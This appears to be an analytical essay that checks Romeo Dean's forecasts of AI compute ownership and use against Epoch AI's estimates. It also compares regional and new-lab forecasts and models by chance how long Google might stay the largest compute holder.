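Dean's forecast of the world's total compute at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimate, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. He put the stock a year earlier at 8.5 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million, and he expected it to roughly double in 2025, when it in fact tripled.

His 100 million for the end of 2027 still looks reasonable, though probably a little low. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report that the world had about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and that the number should double every nine months. That would give about 70 million at the end of 2027. But 20 million is also Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, in H100e. Counting from that earlier date gives a much higher figure:

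20 million × 2<sup>24/9</sup> ≈ 127 million

The nine-month doubling time may not apply to the total stock of computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives that figure for the chips sold each quarter.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. They estimated that progress across all their measures had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. They were grading their own scenario, but Epoch AI's figures support their judgment on total compute.

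The forecasts for individual firms were less accurate. The next table adds the gain Dean expected in 2025 to each firm's holding at the end of 2024.

| Owner | Dean's forecast, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | 5.0 million |
| Amazon | 3.6 million | about 2.4 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | just under 3.5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
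| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.55 million |
| **Share of world stock** | **85%** | **about 69%** |

The forecast for Microsoft was almost exactly right, but the one for xAI was nearly three times too high and the one for Amazon was about 50% too high. Dean was forecasting only nine months ahead and had the companies' own budgets to work from.

Comparing the five firms' gains with expected chip production would have revealed part of the problem. The gains add up to 9.7 million H100e, and Dean expected chipmakers to produce 11 million in the whole year. That would have left 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, every Chinese company and the rest of the world.

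Dean put the share of the stock held by owners outside China, other than the five firms in the table, at 27% at the end of 2024, and he expected it to fall to 14% by the end of 2027. By Epoch AI's estimates, it was still about 27% at the end of 2025.

Two of his other forecast shares for 2027 now look doubtful. Google's share would have to fall from 25% to 18% in two years, which could happen if its compute grew about 15% more slowly than the world's each year. But xAI will probably have about 3.4% of the stock at the end of 2026, and it would need to multiply its compute by about seven to reach 9% a year later.

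### How the users' shares have turned out

Dean also forecast who would use the compute, giving shares for the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. The middle column below assumes that each share grows at a steady rate between those dates. The last column divides Epoch AI's estimates by all 20 million H100e sold, rather than the number running at the time, because this is closer to how Dean counted.

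| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 (forecast) | Steady path, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Google's AI lab | 6% | 16% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 6% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| **All five** | **21%** | **65%** | **30%** | **31%** |

This is a very good result one year into a three-year forecast, although Epoch AI's ranges are wide. In Dean's separate table of training runs, the leading company uses about 9% of the world's compute in late 2025, or 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million.

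The forecast was more accurate about users of compute than about owners, probably because predicting owners requires an extra step. Predicting how much compute OpenAI will use requires estimating how fast OpenAI will grow. Predicting who will own that compute also requires knowing whether Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave will supply it.

xAI's 12% is probably a slip. Dean says that xAI will use all the compute it owns, but he gives it only 9% as an owner, and the users' shares add up better with 9%.

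Most of the predicted change is still to come, so the forecast has had only an easy test so far. For it to hold, the five developers' combined share must more than double in two years, from 31% to 65%. OpenAI, at least, is spending faster than Dean expected. His tables put the leading company's compute costs at $30 billion to $40 billion in 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion.

### How far two developers could go

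The two developers in Epoch AI's example start with 20% of the world's compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and quadruple it each year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so the time it takes to double is:

log(2) ÷ log(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

They reach 80% after two doublings, which take a little under five years. The table shows the example year by year, along with the effect on everyone else.

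| Year | Two developers' share | Growth of everyone else's compute | Share of new compute that the two take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75× | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.64× | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 2.45× | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 2.10× | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 1.28× | 95% |
| 6 | 112% | impossible | 126% |

In the sixth year, the two developers would need more new chips than the whole world makes. Supply for everyone else would shrink well before that, to one new chip in twenty by the fifth year.

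The two developers' combined share of compute also has a practical ceiling below 100%. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute and are unlikely to rent it to OpenAI. The AI labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX used about 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. If these companies keep their shares, the two developers can together reach at most 75%, even if every other user gives up its chips.

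The growth rates therefore have to converge, which can happen in two ways. The developers could slow down to the world's pace, or they could pull the world's pace up to theirs. Epoch AI thinks the second would require an economic transformation. Suppose total spending on chips and data centres is $1 trillion in 2027. If chips improve by 30% a year, quadrupling the compute bought each year means tripling the spending:

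4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Spending would be about $9.5 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop if spending falls short of that, because even a flat budget adds to the stock of compute for years and newer chips are better.

The illustration shows that OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat their 2025 growth for only a few more years. It does not predict that they will reach 80%. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year rather than threefold and the two still quadruple theirs, their share passes 80% after a little over three years. All these figures measure use of compute, not ownership.

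### Forecasts by region

Europe 2031 forecasts how AI data-centre capacity will be divided between regions in 2031. It bases the European share on a database of existing and announced data centres of at least 10 MW. Together these add up to about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. It expects Europe's share to rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5%, because other regions will be growing faster by then.

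The forecast bases China's share on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. The United States' share is what remains after subtracting every other region's, so an error in any of those shares changes the American one.

An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast gives the AI Futures Project's figures, in which other regions have almost no compute by the end of the decade. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has claimed that the US will have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*).

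| Forecast | Year | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | end of the decade | 84% | about 16% | almost none |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | just under 70% | about 15% | about 16% (Europe 5%, others 11%) |
| Bessent | 2028 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The three forecasts agree on China but differ on everywhere else. Europe 2031 expects companies to build most of the data centres they have announced in Europe. Large projects announced in countries such as the UAE, India and South Korea would add almost 24 GW. If the countries outside the United States, China and Europe held 11% of 370 GW, they would have about 41 GW, so they would also need about 17 GW from smaller or later projects. Announced projects are often delayed, but a forecast in which many go ahead seems easier to defend than one in which none are built.

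Bessent gave no method. He put the American share at 50% in 2025, while the AI Futures Project assumes 87% in 2026, so he may have been counting something broader than AI chips.

Europe 2031 measures shares in gigawatts, which flatters China. If Chinese hardware still used 2.5 times as much power per H100e in 2031, 15% of the world's power would give China only about 7% of its computing power:

(15 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (15 ÷ 2.5 + 85) ≈ 6.6%

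In the scenario's more hopeful ending, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% of the world's computing power by 2031. The American share falls by about nine percentage points and the Chinese share by about one and a half. The world total stays the same because chipmakers are already producing close to their limit.

None of this shows which firms will hold the compute. Europe's plan for reaching 15% includes attracting American AI companies, so the region could triple its share while the same firms continued to hold the most compute.

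### Newly founded laboratories

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates how much compute six well-funded young AI laboratories will have at the end of 2028 and forecasts when each will first have a model among the world's best.

| Laboratory | Compute, end of 2028 | Range | First frontier model (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | 0.15–1.8 GW | January 2032 |
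| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | 0.06–1.09 GW | April 2031 |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | 0.01–1.15 GW | January 2038 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | 0.025–0.75 GW | October 2036 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | 0.01–0.6 GW | October 2031 |
| AMI Labs | 0.03 GW | 0.003–0.21 GW | June 2039 |

The six medians add up to 1.7 GW, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

Discovery Loop is the newest of these companies. Jeff Dean, until then one of Google's best-known engineers, launched it with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate scientific research. Google is an investor and supplies its computing power. The top of FutureSearch's forecast range for the company is more than a hundred times the bottom, which is reasonable because the company had not finished its first funding round.

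Its median of 0.21 GW is almost exactly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, two years before OpenAI probably became the largest user of compute among the frontier developers. But by Romeo Dean's estimate, OpenAI then had about 4% of the world's AI data-centre power. The same capacity at the end of 2028 would be at most 0.3%, since he expected a world total of 62 GW by the end of 2027. To reach 10% by the end of 2045, Discovery Loop's share would have to grow by about 23% a year for 17 years.

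Thinking Machines has the best median forecast because Nvidia has agreed to supply it with at least 1 GW of systems from early 2027. FutureSearch discounts the deal heavily. A gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, and the laboratory's known funding is $2 billion plus an undisclosed investment from Nvidia. Nobody has publicly named a site, and deliveries could easily run into 2029.

Newcomers also risk being acquired. FutureSearch gave Reflection AI about a 25% chance of being absorbed by a larger company that mainly wanted its staff. In October 2026, Zvi's *AI #190* listed "Nvidia to buy Reflection" among the week's news. If the purchase goes through, Reflection will stop being an independent holder of compute, as DeepMind did in 2014.

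FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six laboratories has achieved much, and its author forecasts superhuman AI in about 2031. The late dates in the table matter more if progress is slower. By those dates, three of the laboratories would reach the frontier just before the 2040s, with most of their growth in compute still to come.

### Beyond 2031

Commercial researchers forecast the capacity of individual companies, but only a few years ahead. DCNN's *AI data centre capacity to surge from 2.3GW to 150GW* describes a report by Structure Research that follows 14 companies to 2030 and distinguishes owners of capacity from users. The announcement doesn't give any company's share. Its starting figure of 2.3 GW must use a narrow definition of AI data centre capacity, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025.

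The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040, and the group says it is not a prediction. The project's newest forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), predicts when AI will take over coding, with dates slightly earlier than before.

The lack of firm-level forecasts for the 2040s is understandable. Romeo Dean's forecast of xAI's holdings was off by a factor of nearly three after nine months, and such errors build up over twenty years.

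### What chance alone would do

A simple model can show how quickly they build up. It is an illustration, and nobody has published it as a forecast. Every firm's compute grows at the same rate each year, apart from a random shock of its own:

next year's compute = this year's compute × common growth × e<sup>shock</sup>

The shocks average zero and are independent between firms and between years. A typical shock of 0.2 leaves a firm about 22% above or 18% below the common path. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which would count as a shock of about 0.29.

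Common growth multiplies every firm's compute equally, so it cancels out when two firms are compared. The chances are therefore the same whether the world's stock grows quickly or slowly. The chance that a leader is still ahead of one rival after a given number of years is:

Φ(ln(leader ÷ rival) ÷ (typical shock × √(2 × years)))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Google had about 1.43 times as much compute as Microsoft at the end of 2025. With shocks of 0.2 over 20 years:

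0.358 ÷ (0.2 × √40) ≈ 0.28, and Φ(0.28) ≈ 61%

Google also has to stay ahead of everyone else. The third column of the table includes the other four hyperscalers. The last column adds CoreWeave, xAI and 20 small firms that each start with 170,000 H100e.

| Typical yearly shock | Google still ahead of Microsoft | Ahead of all four other hyperscalers | Ahead of 22 smaller firms as well |
|---|---|---|---|
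| 0.1 | 71% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 32% | 26% |

With shocks of 0.2, Google is still the firm most likely to be first after 20 years, but its chance is only 43%. That is near the bottom of the 40% to 70% range that the history of market leaders suggests.

Small firms hardly affect the forecast unless the model's shocks are large. A firm with 170,000 H100e starts with about a thirtieth of Google's compute, and shocks of ordinary size rarely close a gap that wide. However, newcomers such as xAI and CoreWeave grew in jumps that the model leaves out, so these jumps have to be added separately. If there is a one-in-five chance that such a newcomer takes first place by 2045, Google's chance of being first falls from 43% to about 34%.

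Even a small lasting advantage, however, makes the leader much more likely to stay ahead. If cheaper chips let Google grow 2% faster than its rivals every year, its chance of still being ahead of Microsoft rises from 61% to 73%, and its chance of being ahead of all four other hyperscalers rises from 43% to 58%.

Shocks may also fade. A company that overbuilds one year can cut back the next, and one that falls behind can catch up. If each shock lost a fifth of its remaining effect every year, Google would have a 78% chance of still being ahead of Microsoft after 20 years.

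But good and bad years can come in runs, for example when a successful product pays for several years of expansion. If half of each year's shock carried over into the next year's growth, and the typical shock stayed at 0.2, the firms would diverge much faster, and Google's chance against Microsoft would fall to 57%.
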